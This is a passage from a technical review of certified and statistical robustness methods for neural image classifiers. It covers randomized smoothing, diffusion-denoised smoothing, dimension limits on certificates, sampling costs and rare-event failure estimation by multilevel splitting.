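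Li and colleagues then obtained a larger radius with tools from information theory. Both bounds always understated the robustness of g, and Cohen and colleagues replaced them with the exact bound. Salman and colleagues, one of the two groups behind the later proof, also improved the training of f by including attacks on the smoothed classifier in it.

The same principle applies to changes in the training data. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, treat the whole training set as part of the input. They train many models on random subsets with added noise, and certify that an attacker who corrupts a limited number of training examples cannot change the models' majority vote.

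### Certified accuracy

Researchers compare smoothed classifiers by certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that g classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Because certified accuracy is an average over a test set, it may not hold for deployment inputs that are darker or blurrier than the test pictures. Fewer of those inputs may get a useful radius, but each radius is still valid because it is certified for that specific input, wherever the input came from.

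On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, PixelDP had reached a certified accuracy of 16% at radius 0.5. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reported 49% at the same radius, 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0. At the time, no other certified defence worked on ImageNet at full resolution.

Greater robustness came with lower accuracy on unaltered pictures. The classifier with the best result at radius 0.5 used σ = 0.25 and labelled 67% of unaltered pictures correctly. The best one at radius 3.0 used σ = 1.0 and labelled 44% correctly, because stronger noise obscures the object in the picture as well as the attack.

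### Removing the noise before classifying

The theorem holds for any f, but the radius is useful only if f recognises noisy pictures, and networks trained on clean pictures usually do not. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) measured the effect at σ = 0.5. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, smoothing a network trained without noise gave a certified accuracy of 8.4% at radius zero, worse than random guessing. Training with noise raised this to 63.4%. On ImageNet, it raised certified accuracy from 0.4% to 56.5%.

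Until 2020, certifiers therefore had to train a special classifier for each noise level. Denoised smoothing avoids this by putting a denoiser, a network trained to remove the noise, in front of an ordinary classifier and treating the two together as f. Since the theorem assumes nothing about f, a poor denoiser reduces the certified accuracy but never makes a certificate false. Early versions with purpose-built denoisers reached only 33% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5.

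Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model instead, an image generator that learns to restore pictures from noise. During training, such a model sees pictures of the form √a·x + √(1 − a)·noise, where a falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise level rises. Smoothing produces x + σ·noise. Multiplying that by √a gives exactly the kind of picture the model expects, provided that

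σ² = (1 − a)/a.

For σ = 0.5 on the model's pixel scale, a is 0.8. The certifier finds the matching noise level, rescales the noisy image, denoises it and passes the result to the classifier.

Image generators normally remove noise in hundreds of small steps. Carlini and colleagues take the model's best estimate of the clean picture after a single step, which is faster and proved more accurate. They argue that each further step adds fresh noise and so can only destroy information about the original. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) supports this, finding that the variance from extra steps systematically lowered accuracy on clean pictures. Using a publicly available diffusion model and classifier with no further training, Carlini and colleagues reached 71.1% at radius 0.5, 14 percentage points above the previous best. At radius 3.0 they reached only 13.1%, compared with 23.4%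 for the best specially trained classifier.

### The best figures so far

Much of the work since then has dealt with the denoiser's mistakes. Under heavy noise, it may produce an image of a different object from the one in the original picture. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) excludes such images when adapting the classifier, since their labels would be wrong. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, search for noise that the denoiser misestimates in the way most likely to cause misclassification, then train the classifier on the results. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, train one network, without a separate denoiser, to represent a picture the same way at every noise level.

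| ImageNet certified accuracy | Test pictures | Noisy copies of each | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 500 | 100,000 | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% |
| *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, 2024 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 71.9% | 60.1% | 45.8% | 39.4% |
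| Lei and colleagues, 2025 | 500 | 100,000 | 64.0% | 51.2% | 40.0% | 32.6% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 100 | 10,000 | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% |

Hedayatnia and colleagues have the highest figure in every column, and they also report 29% at radius 3.0. But they tested only 100 pictures, so the margin of error is about nine points either way, and their lead at radius 0.5 may be due to chance. Their comparison on the same 100 pictures is more informative, with a version of Carlini and colleagues' method that used a retrained classifier reaching 68% at radius 0.5 and 22% at radius 3.0.

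Each row also combines several classifiers, because researchers report the best σ for each radius, whereas an operator has to choose a single σ. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports this tradeoff for Carlini and colleagues' method on ImageNet. At σ = 0.5, the method certified 64.4% of images at radius 0.5 but none at radius 2.0, which is beyond the limit of 3.20σ = 1.6. At σ = 1.0, it certified 24.0% at radius 2.0 but only 47.8% at radius 0.5.

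Sun and colleagues proved, and formalised in the proof language Lean, that σ may vary from input to input as long as it stays constant within the certified radius. Without that condition, an attacker could change the answer by changing σ. To meet it, they use one smoothed classifier to choose σ and another to label the picture. The final radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' certified radii, and δ is split between the two steps. The system certified 60.6% at radius 0.5 and 17.0% at 2.0. It covers the whole range of radii, but a classifier with a well-chosen fixed σ does better at each end.

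Some higher figures do not describe a smoothed classifier. Lin and colleagues report 81.1% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 with a network trained without noise, and certify each picture in under a second. They approximate how noise would affect the network's outputs and draw their 100,000 samples from that approximation, instead of running the network on noisy copies. The Clopper-Pearson bound covers the error from sampling the approximation, but not the difference between the approximation and the network, which can be very large. Their method gives 85.4% at radius zero, where direct sampling of a network also trained without noise gave 8.4%. Cohen and colleagues' theorem requires a valid lower bound on the real pA, so it does not support these radii.

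## What input dimension and sampling cost do to smoothing certificates

A certified radius is a Euclidean length, so the protection it gives each pixel depends on the size of the image. Changing all d values of an input by t produces a change of length t√d. A 224 by 224 ImageNet image in three colours has 150,528 values, whose square root is about 388. With values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a radius of 0.5 therefore allows every value to change by only 0.5/388, or about 0.0013, which is a third of one grey level on a scale of 0 to 255. On a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 values, the same radius allows 2.3 grey levels.

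Standard attacks are much larger. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) mention two commonly studied attacks, which change every value by up to 8 or 16 grey levels. Changing every value in an ImageNet picture by 8 levels gives a change of length 12.2, about 24 times the radius of 0.5. Since 100,000 noisy copies can certify a radius of at most 3.81σ, certifying 12.2 would require a σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the difference between black and white. Even at σ = 1.0, the classifier of Cohen and colleagues got fewer than half of the unaltered pictures right.

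### Why other kinds of noise do not help

Gaussian noise suits Euclidean distance, so researchers looked for noise that would suit small changes to every pixel. Such changes are small in ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single value. Both distances belong to the ℓp family, which raises the size of each change to the power p, adds the results and takes the pth root. Euclidean distance is the case p = 2. As p grows, the largest change has more influence on the result, and ℓ∞ distance is the limit.

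Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, proved a limit for noise that is independent from value to value, with the same symmetric, continuous distribution of variance σ² for each. From pA and pB alone, nobody can certify an ℓp radius larger than

σ / (2√2 · d^(1/2 − 1/p)) × (1/√(1 − pA) + 1/√pB).

For p = 2 the exponent is zero, so the limit does not depend on d. For larger p the limit falls as d grows, and for ℓ∞ it is proportional to 1/√d.

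The proof uses a classifier whose answer depends only on the sum of the d input values. Independent noise partly cancels in a sum, so it typically moves the sum by about σ√d. An attacker who adds t to every value moves the sum by td, which is enough to change the answer once t reaches a modest multiple of σ/√d. A certificate based only on pA and pB must hold for every classifier with those probabilities, including this one.

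Kumar and colleagues proved a tighter limit for the family of noise distributions that includes Gaussian and Laplace noise, and Gaussian noise reaches it to within a constant factor when pA is close to one. Uniform noise is far worse. If it fills a box around the input, the limit is 2√3σ/d^(1 − 1/p), however consistent the classifier is. With σ = 0.5, the Euclidean radius on an ImageNet picture stays below 0.0045, compared with 1.16 for Gaussian noise at pA = 0.99. On CIFAR-10, the shape of the noise had almost no effect on accuracy at a given σ, so uniform noise does not make up for its smaller radius by being easier to classify.

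Blum and colleagues allow any noise distribution, including one whose values depend on each other, but require the certificate to work for every base classifier. If the probability of some event differs greatly between the noisy copies of an input before and after an attack, a classifier built to detect that event will change its answer. The total variation distance between the two sets of copies, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event, therefore can't exceed the lead that the certificate requires of the top class. For ℓp attacks with p above 2, this limit forces the variance of at least 99% of the noise values to grow at least in proportion to d^(1 − 2/p), where d is the input dimension. For ℓ∞, this is d itself. Because pixel values stay between 0 and 255, the noise must eventually obscure the image as d grows.

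How soon this happens depends on constants. For an 8-level attack on an ImageNet picture, with the top class at 75% and the runner-up at 25%, the formula of Blum and colleagues requires an average noise level of only about 0.6, which ImageNet classifiers can tolerate. Gaussian smoothing needs σ = 18. For independent noise, the limit of Kumar and colleagues gives a minimum of 8.6, which is far too high to be useful. The theorems rule out independent noise at this picture size, but leave some room for an undiscovered distribution with dependent values.

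### Using more information about the classifier

Both theorems require a certificate to hold for a whole set of classifiers, and *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues, 2022) attributes the limits to this requirement. Its example uses noise spread uniformly through a ball and a rival class that fills only a very thin cone with its tip at the input. Almost every noisy copy gets the right label before and after any small attack, so the smoothed classifier's prediction stays correct. But a certificate that uses only pA must cover the worst case, in which every point outside the original ball belongs to the rival class. In high dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface. With 3,072 input values, moving the ball by a tenth of its radius leaves only 0.6% of its volume inside the original, so the certificate fails.

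Real networks show signs of the same problem. On CIFAR-10, Ettedgui and colleagues compared a network's predictions under uniform noise of two slightly different radii. For nearly half of the correctly classified images, the probability of the leading class was higher at the larger radius. This cannot happen where the usual certificate is the best possible, so a better one exists for those images.

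The method measures the classifier's answers under several noise distributions and calculates the worst case among classifiers that match all the measurements. The smoothed classifier stays the same, so its accuracy does not suffer. With enough distributions, the certificate comes as close as desired to the classifier's true robustness, so in principle the method escapes the 2020 limits. However, the number of distributions used in the proof grows exponentially with d, because the construction probes the classifier cell by cell on a fine grid, much like the exhaustive search that smoothing was meant to avoid. Knowing something about the shape of the decision boundary reduces this number, but nobody has that knowledge for a typical image network.

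### Smoothing two half-size pictures

In *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) set out to fix a decline in the Euclidean radius as the input dimension d grows, although by the results above Gaussian smoothing has no such decline. They start from another group's limit on the radius, which is 5/√d times the radius of a ball that contains roughly a share pA of the noise. For Gaussian noise, that ball's radius is about σ√d, so the limit is about 5σ for any d. Their graph shows a decline because they set σ to 1/√d.

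Their method divides the pixels between two smaller pictures, adds noise to each, and has a separate network classify each one. The smoothed classifier returns the class with the highest total probability. (Sun and colleagues use the same name, dual randomized smoothing, for their unrelated method of varying σ.) If the leading class has probabilities pA1 and pA2 in the two halves, the certified radius is

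(σ/√2)(Φ⁻¹(pA1) + Φ⁻¹(pA2)).

When both halves have the same pA as the full picture, the certified radius is √2 times the usual one, a gain of 41%. The gain is the same for every d, so the method improves a constant but does not remove the dimension limits. It requires two networks, and each receives fewer pixels. If that lowers pA from 0.99 to 0.95, the gain disappears. Xia and colleagues report higher accuracy and larger radii on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which suggests that the two halves usually keep enough information.

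### Discarding implausible noisy copies

Many of the noisy copies are unrealistic images. A system could discard copies that look implausible, or that the network classifies with low confidence, and count votes only among the rest. This can raise the leading class's share of the votes, but *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that the usual formula can then give a false radius.

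Suppose the filter discards nine copies in ten and the leading class gets 90% of the remaining votes. The theorem applies to the probability that a copy both survives the filter and gets the label, which is 0.09 for the leading class. Using 0.09 for that class and 0.01 for the runner-up gives a valid radius of 0.49σ. Putting 0.9 into the formula instead gives 1.28σ, which isn't valid because the share among survivors also depends on how many copies survive, and an attack can change that number. In a one-dimensional example with σ = 1, using the share among survivors certifies a radius of 0.19, although the answer changes at a distance of 0.10. Khilji and colleagues also found label changes inside radii calculated this way for a confidence filter released by other researchers.

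The usual formula remains valid if the retained set is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points, as the box of legal pixel values does. Clipping noisy values back into the legal range is also safe, because the clipping counts as part of the base classifier. For nonconvex sets, the certifier can always use the smaller joint probabilities, or can sometimes get a larger radius by proving a limit on how widely the retained noise spreads. Filtering is then sound and can raise pA, but it does not remove the dimension limits, because the length of an 8-level change to every pixel still grows with √d.

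### What sampling costs

Certifying even a modest radius takes a lot of computing. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 runs per ImageNet picture, which took about 110 seconds on one GPU. *RRISE* calculates that certifying all 50,000 pictures at that rate would take over 1,500 GPU-hours. Taking 110 seconds per input is also too slow for certifying new inputs while a car or a speech recogniser is in use.

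Adaptive methods draw fewer noisy copies of an input when more would barely change the radius. In *RRISE*'s tests, two such methods cut the runs per CIFAR-10 image from 10,000 to averages of about 2,400 and 2,800, with almost no change in certified accuracy. These methods still certify each input from its own noisy copies. If the votes determine when sampling stops, the method needs a confidence bound designed for early stopping.

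### Predicting the radius

*RRISE* does the sampling in advance. A second network, the surrogate, learns to predict from the clean image how often the base classifier would give each class under noise. Preparing the surrogate's CIFAR-10 training data took 500 million runs of the base classifier, on 10,000 noisy copies of each of 50,000 images. Each new image then takes one run of the surrogate.

The surrogate's prediction carries no guarantee by itself, so the developers measure its errors on held-out pictures. For each picture, they draw noisy copies, calculate a Clopper-Pearson lower bound on the probability of the predicted class, and record how far the surrogate's predicted probability exceeds that bound. They then choose an offset that covers this excess for all but a stated share of pictures. For a new picture, the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(predicted probability − offset), provided the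 difference exceeds one half.

Compared with drawing 10,000 copies per input, the method makes up for its initial computation after about 50,000 inputs on CIFAR-10 and 100,000 on Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class set of pictures smaller than ImageNet's. Compared with the adaptive methods above, it takes 180,000 to 210,000 inputs on CIFAR-10. Its reported certified accuracy at radius zero is within 0.84 percentage points of that of direct sampling on all four datasets.

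However, that comparison allows a failure rate of 25%, so the probability may be overestimated for up to one picture in four. Lower failure rates require larger offsets. On CIFAR-100, the offset rises from 0.16 at a 25% failure rate to 0.57 at 5% and 0.76 at 1%. A probability can't exceed 1, so subtracting 0.57 leaves at most 0.43, and no picture can have a positive radius at the 5% or 1% rate. Yet *RRISE* reports a certified accuracy of 33.91% at every failure rate. That figure therefore can't be the share of pictures that are correctly classified and have a positive radius, which is how the paper defines certified accuracy. The same figure appears in the headline comparison, so that result is doubtful as well. The method does save computation, but it hasn't produced useful certificates at strict failure rates on the harder datasets.

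### Approving a fixed radius

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) proposes a proxy certificate that only approves or rejects an input at one radius chosen in advance, rather than predicting a radius. It approves the input when the network gives the predicted class high enough confidence on a single noisy copy.

The confidence threshold is set by running ordinary smoothing on 200 to 500 unlabelled held-out images. A false approval, meaning approval of an answer that an attack has changed, can occur only on images that smoothing fails to certify. The threshold must keep approvals of these images rare enough that false approvals affect at most a share α of future inputs. Because an attack can also raise the chance of approval, the calibration must meet a stricter target, Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ) for radius r and noise level σ. With α = 5% and σ =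 0.5, the target is 2.7% at radius 0.14 and 0.4% at radius 0.5.

At radius 0.75 the target is 0.08%, which is too low to establish with 500 pictures. The calibration rule counts the next input as a failure before seeing it, so the lowest failure rate it can establish with n pictures is 1/(n + 1), or 0.2% here. A variant that draws thousands of noisy copies of each calibration picture reaches this radius.

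Ordinary smoothing took 2,000 runs per ImageNet picture in these tests. The proxy takes 51, of which 50 choose the label and one decides on approval, so the whole procedure is about 39 times cheaper. The savings come with a loss of certified accuracy that grows with the radius:

| Radius | Smoothing, 2,000 runs | Proxy, 51 runs | False approvals by the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 56.1% | 48.5% | 2.3% |
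| 0.25 | 53.6% | 41.7% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 47.6% | 28.0% | 0.3% |

An operator can recover the lost approvals by running ordinary smoothing whenever the proxy rejects an input. At radius 0.14 this takes 829 runs on average, fewer than ordinary smoothing alone by a factor of 2.4. Zargarbashi and colleagues quote a certified accuracy of 41.2% at this radius for LipNeXt, the network whose outputs can change only at a limited rate. LipNeXt needs only one run, and its certificates hold for each picture without sampling error, so it may be the better choice for an operator who can replace the network.

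### From each input to most inputs

Both methods replace a claim about each input with a claim about most inputs from a distribution. In ordinary smoothing, the failure bound δ covers only the randomness of the certifier's noise samples, so it holds for every input. The failure rate of the calibrated methods also depends on which inputs are drawn. If the surrogate in *RRISE* overestimates the radius of a particular picture, it will do so every time that picture appears.

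The false-approval rate is an average, so failures can be concentrated in one class. If a class makes up 5% of all inputs, a proxy could falsely approve every member of it and still satisfy α = 5%. The rate is also a fraction of all inputs, not just approved ones. At radius 0.5 the proxy approves 29% of pictures, so false approvals of 5% of all inputs would make up 17% of approvals. The measured rate was much lower than the guarantee allows.

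The guarantee in *RRISE* assumes that new inputs are exchangeable with the calibration pictures, so it does not cover inputs that an attacker has altered. The surrogate is an ordinary network, and a small change to the input could mislead it. Zargarbashi and colleagues need exchangeability only for the clean input, and their bound covers any change to it within the chosen radius. If the clean inputs change over time, they suggest recalibrating by running the compute-intensive full certificate on a few recent ones. They recommend their method for uses that can tolerate some false approvals, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs need the full certificate.

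## Estimating very small failure probabilities

Randomized smoothing protects against an attacker who chooses the input. When inputs are random, the certifier needs to know the probability that the network fails, which may be very small for a good network. A run of tests without failures gives only an upper bound on this probability. Engineers can also use an estimate of the probability itself to tell whether more training has helped.

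The simplest estimate is the share of failures among N inputs drawn from P. If the true failure probability is p, the expected number of failures is Np, with a standard deviation of about √(Np), so the relative error is about 1/√(Np). A relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures, which takes about 100/p draws. If p is one in a billion, this is 10¹¹ draws, or about three years of computing at a millisecond per draw. Bousquet (2024), in *Computing conservative probabilities of rare events with surrogates*, warns that the relative error of most sampling methods grows without limit as p falls.

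### Reaching failure in stages

Plain sampling uses only one fact about each input, which is whether s(x) reaches zero. Multilevel splitting, which dates from a 1951 paper on particle transmission, also uses how close the score came. It sets levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K = 0 and writes the failure probability as a product:

P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ 0 given s ≥ L_{K−1}).

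A modest sample is enough to estimate each factor, even when the product is tiny. The adaptive version, which Webb and colleagues apply to neural networks, chooses the levels as it runs:

1. Draw N inputs from P and calculate s(x) for each.
2. Rank the inputs by score. Set the next level at the score that the worst fraction ρ of them reach, or at zero if that score is above zero.
3. Multiply the running estimate by the share of inputs at or above the new level.
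4. Discard the inputs below the level, and copy the survivors at random until there are N again.
5. Move each copy with M steps of the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm.
6. Go back to the ranking step, and stop when the level reaches zero. If the running estimate falls below a floor P_min first, stop and return zero.

Without the moves in step 5, the sample would soon consist of many copies of a few inputs. Each Metropolis-Hastings step proposes a small random change to an input. If the change would take the score below the current level, the algorithm rejects it. Otherwise, the algorithm always accepts the change if the new input has a higher density under P than the old one, and if not, accepts it with a probability equal to the ratio of the new density to the old. After enough steps, the resulting input barely depends on the starting point and behaves like a draw from P restricted to scores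 above the level. Webb and colleagues adjust the size of the changes so that the algorithm accepts about 23% of them.

The method evaluates the network about N × M × K times in total. The N chains can run in parallel, but the steps and levels must run in sequence. The method needs only the value of s(x), so it works for any kind of network. A successful run also produces a varied set of failing inputs that engineers can use for retraining.

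The algorithm needs the floor because the true probability may be exactly zero. In that case the score never reaches zero, so the algorithm would keep adding levels forever without a floor.

### A case with a known answer

Suppose the inputs are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the network fails whenever the first input is at least 6. The property function is s(x) = x₁ − 6, and the failing inputs form a half-space six standard deviations from the mean. The failure probability is Φ(−6), or 9.87 × 10⁻¹⁰, regardless of the number of other inputs.

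With ρ = 0.1, each round keeps the tenth of the inputs with the largest x₁. The first level is at about x₁ = 1.28, above which a tenth of the Gaussian's probability lies. The next eight are at about 2.33, 3.09, 3.72, 4.26, 4.75, 5.20, 5.61 and 5.998. After nine levels the running estimate is 10⁻⁹, which is then multiplied by 0.987, the probability that an input above the ninth level also exceeds 6.

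If every round uses N independent draws, the estimate of a single factor ρ has a relative variance of (1 − ρ)/(ρN), which is 9/N here. Multiplying independent estimates adds their relative variances, to a good approximation, so nine factors give 81/N. A relative error of 10% means a relative variance of 0.01, which requires N = 8,100. The whole calculation would use about 81,000 draws, compared with 10¹¹ for plain sampling.

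In practice, the method cannot draw directly from the restricted distributions, so it uses Metropolis-Hastings steps, which require extra evaluations. With M = 1,000, the same accuracy takes about 73 million evaluations, assuming the chains mix well enough to act like independent draws. Plain sampling would still need about 1,400 times as many.

Discarding fewer inputs in each round lowers the variance but adds rounds. With ρ = 0.5, the example takes about 30 levels and has a relative variance of about 30/N. Bousquet gives p² ln(1/p)/N as the lowest achievable variance in large samples, which is a relative variance of about 21/N here. Real chains do not fully follow this theory. For example, when Webb and colleagues raised ρ to 0.25 or 0.5, the estimates became biased unless they also used more steps per level, so they settled on 0.1.

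### How the estimates compare with exact verification

Webb and colleagues first ran splitting on the 500 collision-detection properties for which exact verdicts exist, with N = 10,000, M = 1,000 and ρ = 0.1. Splitting found a counterexample for all 172 properties that have one, including the eight for which none of ten billion random inputs had been a counterexample, and returned zero for the other 328. A typical run took about 3 seconds, compared with about 3 minutes for plain sampling.

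The estimates barely varied over 30 repeated runs. They also matched plain sampling for probabilities above about 3 in 10 million, the range where plain sampling was reliable. For rarer failures, exact verification confirms that counterexamples exist but does not measure how common they are, so this experiment has no independent check on the smallest estimates.

The next tests estimated the probability that random changes to all the pixels of a given picture, each up to a fixed size, would alter the label assigned by an image classifier. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, 250 steps per level gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 gave high accuracy. CIFAR-10 pictures have about four times as many inputs and needed more steps. The largest network had about two million parameters, and the computer's memory limited N to 300. By the idealised formula, an estimate of one in a billion would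 then have a relative error of about 52%, still accurate enough to establish the order of magnitude. Each estimate took 5 to 15 minutes. Plain sampling took about an hour for five million draws, and its estimates agreed with those from splitting where failures were common enough for it to find any.

An estimated failure probability can add information to a yes-or-no verdict, as an experiment by Webb and colleagues shows. They tracked an MNIST classifier during training meant to make it robust to changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its robustness to changes of up to 0.2 also improved, but its robustness to changes of up to 0.3 began to decline after about 20 passes through the data. The certification method built into the training ran out of memory for changes of 0.2 and 0.3, so it could not have revealed these effects.

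### Sampling where failures are common

Importance sampling takes a different route. The tester draws inputs from a proposal distribution in which failures are common, and corrects for the change by weighting each one. If π(x) is the density of P and q(x) the density of the proposal, then

P(s(X) ≥ 0) = E_q[1{s(X) ≥ 0} × π(X)/q(X)].

E_q is an average over draws from the proposal, and 1{s(X) ≥ 0} equals 1 for a failing input and 0 otherwise. The identity holds because an input that is a thousand times more likely under the proposal than under P gets a weight of 1/1000. The proposal must be able to produce every failing input that P can produce, or the average will leave some of them out.

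In the half-space example, a good proposal is the same Gaussian with its centre moved to x₁ = 6. Half of the draws fail, and the relative variance of the estimate is about 6.9/N. About 690 draws give an error of 10%, far fewer than splitting requires. However, choosing this proposal requires knowing where the failures are.

The weights become unstable when there are many inputs, because the weight of a draw is a product of ratios, one for each independent input, and small mismatches multiply. Suppose the proposal is 10% wider than P in every direction. The relative variance of the weights is only 0.08 with five inputs, but it is above 10²⁰ with the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image. A few extremely rare draws then carry nearly all the weight. Most samples contain none of them and give an estimate that is far too low, but the estimate is far too high if a sample does contain one. *RoMA* (2021)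 makes the same objection to importance sampling for neural networks, and Webb and colleagues chose splitting partly for this reason.

Attacks on the network can help find a proposal distribution. *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling* uses attacks to locate vulnerable regions, then samples around them. According to the paper, the result depends on how good the attacks are, and the method cannot handle data with as many dimensions as ImageNet images.

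### Failures that the chains never reach

Splitting has no weights that can become unstable, but it relies on the score to guide the chains to the failures. In the half-space example, the score rises steadily toward the failure region. Suppose the network also fails whenever x₁ is below −5, but the score does not rise as x₁ approaches −5 from above. The score is 1 in this new region and x₁ − 6 everywhere else. The new region has a probability of 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, so the true failure probability is about 290 times higher than before.

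A run with N = 10,000 has about one chance in 350 of including such an input in its first sample. If it doesn't, every input that survives the first round has x₁ above 1.28. The algorithm rejects any input with x₁ between −5 and 1.28, so a chain could reach the other region only by crossing that gap in a single step. When a network has hundreds of input coordinates, each step changes any one coordinate only slightly. Such a jump is then practically impossible, and the run returns an estimate of about 10⁻⁹.

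Repeating the run is unlikely to expose the mistake. There is about a 92% chance that thirty runs would all miss the region, and their estimates would then agree closely. If one run did start with an input from the region, copies of that input would take over the sample within four rounds, and the estimate would be about 10⁻⁴, about 350 times too high. The average would be right over a huge number of runs, but thirty is far too few.

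Longer chains don't help here either, although they do when the failing regions are connected and the chains are merely slow. In that case, doubling M until the estimate stops changing is a sensible check. Another search method, such as a gradient attack, may find a region the chains missed. Webb and colleagues suggest chains that follow the gradient of the score, which should mix faster than random steps. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (2023) uses gradients in an estimator of failure probabilities and reports high efficiency. But gradients still point towards higher scores, and in the example above they would lead the chains away from the hidden region.

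### Choosing a score for driving simulations

The choice of score matters even more when the system under test is a whole vehicle. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulation as a function that turns a sequence of disturbances, such as sensor noise or the actions of other drivers, into a sequence of states. The probability distribution of the disturbances comes from experts or data. The failure probability is the chance that a random sequence of disturbances leads to a violation, so splitting can treat the entire sequence as one input.

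Such inputs have many dimensions. A 20-second scene with three disturbances every tenth of a second has 600, enough to make the weights in importance sampling hard to control. Splitting works better in high dimensions, but it needs a score that measures how near a scene came to a crash. Corso and colleagues name the miss distance, the smallest distance between two vehicles during the scene, as a common choice.

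Miss distance can be a poor measure of how close a scene is to a crash. A car waiting half a metre behind another at a traffic light has a smaller miss distance than a car that crosses two metres in front of a speeding lorry. Splitting based on miss distance would keep the first scene and discard the second, although a slight delay would turn the second into a crash.

Scores derived from a formal safety rule have a related weakness. Corso and colleagues explain that the variable with the largest numbers can dominate the score. One of their examples is a rule that two aircraft must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. The usual score for this rule depends on whichever separation exceeds its limit by more. When the aircraft are miles apart, only the horizontal distance counts, so the score is the same whether they fly at the same altitude or are safely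 separated in height. Rescaling the variables reduces the problem but requires knowing their ranges.

### When a result of zero is an upper bound

The algorithm of Webb and colleagues returns zero when the running estimate falls below P_min. A zero means that the final estimate would also have been below P_min, but it does not bound the true probability. If the score in the earlier example rose only to −1 on the right-hand side, most runs would return zero, however low P_min was set, even though the network failed with a probability of 2.87 × 10⁻⁷. In the MNIST experiment, P_min was e^(−250), or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, and a zero there does not establish that the true failure probability is below that value.

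According to Bousquet, a certification authority needs an upper bound on the failure probability that holds with a stated confidence at the actual sample size, preferably one of the same order of magnitude as the true value. Many estimators have a guarantee only in the limit of infinitely many samples, which is of little use when nobody can tell how close a given sample is to that limit.

Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, turn splitting into a test of this kind. The certifier sets a critical probability in advance and declares the network locally robust if the estimated failure probability is below it. Their guarantees are non-asymptotic, meaning they hold at finite sample sizes. They report that the test needs few evaluations, even for large networks.

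An idealised form of splitting shows how to bound the failure probability p. Each step replaces only the lowest-scoring of N inputs with a fresh draw from P restricted to higher scores. If the score varies continuously, the number of replacements before all N inputs fail follows a Poisson distribution with mean N ln(1/p). Rarer failures take more replacements to reach, so a long run is evidence that p is small. With N = 100 and p at one in a billion or more, the mean is at most 2,072, and fewer than 1% of runs need more than 2,180 replacements. If at least one of the N inputs still doesn't fail after 2,180 replacements, the certifier can stop and state with 99% confidence that p is below one in a billion. Plain testing needs 4.6 billion tests without a failure to support the same statement.

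The saving depends on the replacements being fresh draws. A fresh draw would land in an isolated failing region with the correct probability, but a chain that starts from a surviving input may never reach it. The 99% confidence level is then wrong, and the error can't be detected from the run. A clean test run doesn't have this weakness because it assumes only that the inputs are independent draws from P.

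### Bounds that need no sampling

For networks with few inputs, software can bound the failure probability with certainty. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, start with a box that contains all allowed inputs. Their program calculates an interval guaranteed to contain the score of every input in the box, where the sign of the score shows whether an input fails. If the whole interval lies on one side of zero, either every input in the box fails or none does, and the program doesn't need to split the box. Otherwise, it cuts the box in two and repeats the calculation on the smaller boxes, taking those with the highest probability first.

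The total probability of the boxes that certainly fail is a lower bound on the failure probability, and 1 minus the total probability of the boxes that certainly pass is an upper bound. Both bounds are valid whenever the user stops the program, and δ is zero. However, the program ignores rounding errors in its arithmetic. It also requires an input distribution, such as a uniform or Gaussian, for which a computer can calculate the probability of a box.

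Boetius and colleagues tested it on the ACAS Xu property that 35 of the networks violate, with inputs drawn uniformly from the property's input set:

| Network | Exact failure probability | Time for the exact value | Bounds after 1 minute | Bounds after 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,3 | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min | 0.61% to 2.26% | 1.12% to 1.75% |
| 4,9 | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min | 0.00% to 1.55% | 0.08% to 0.29% |
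| 5,8 | 2.20% | 4 h 35 min | 1.55% to 3.10% | 1.97% to 2.57% |

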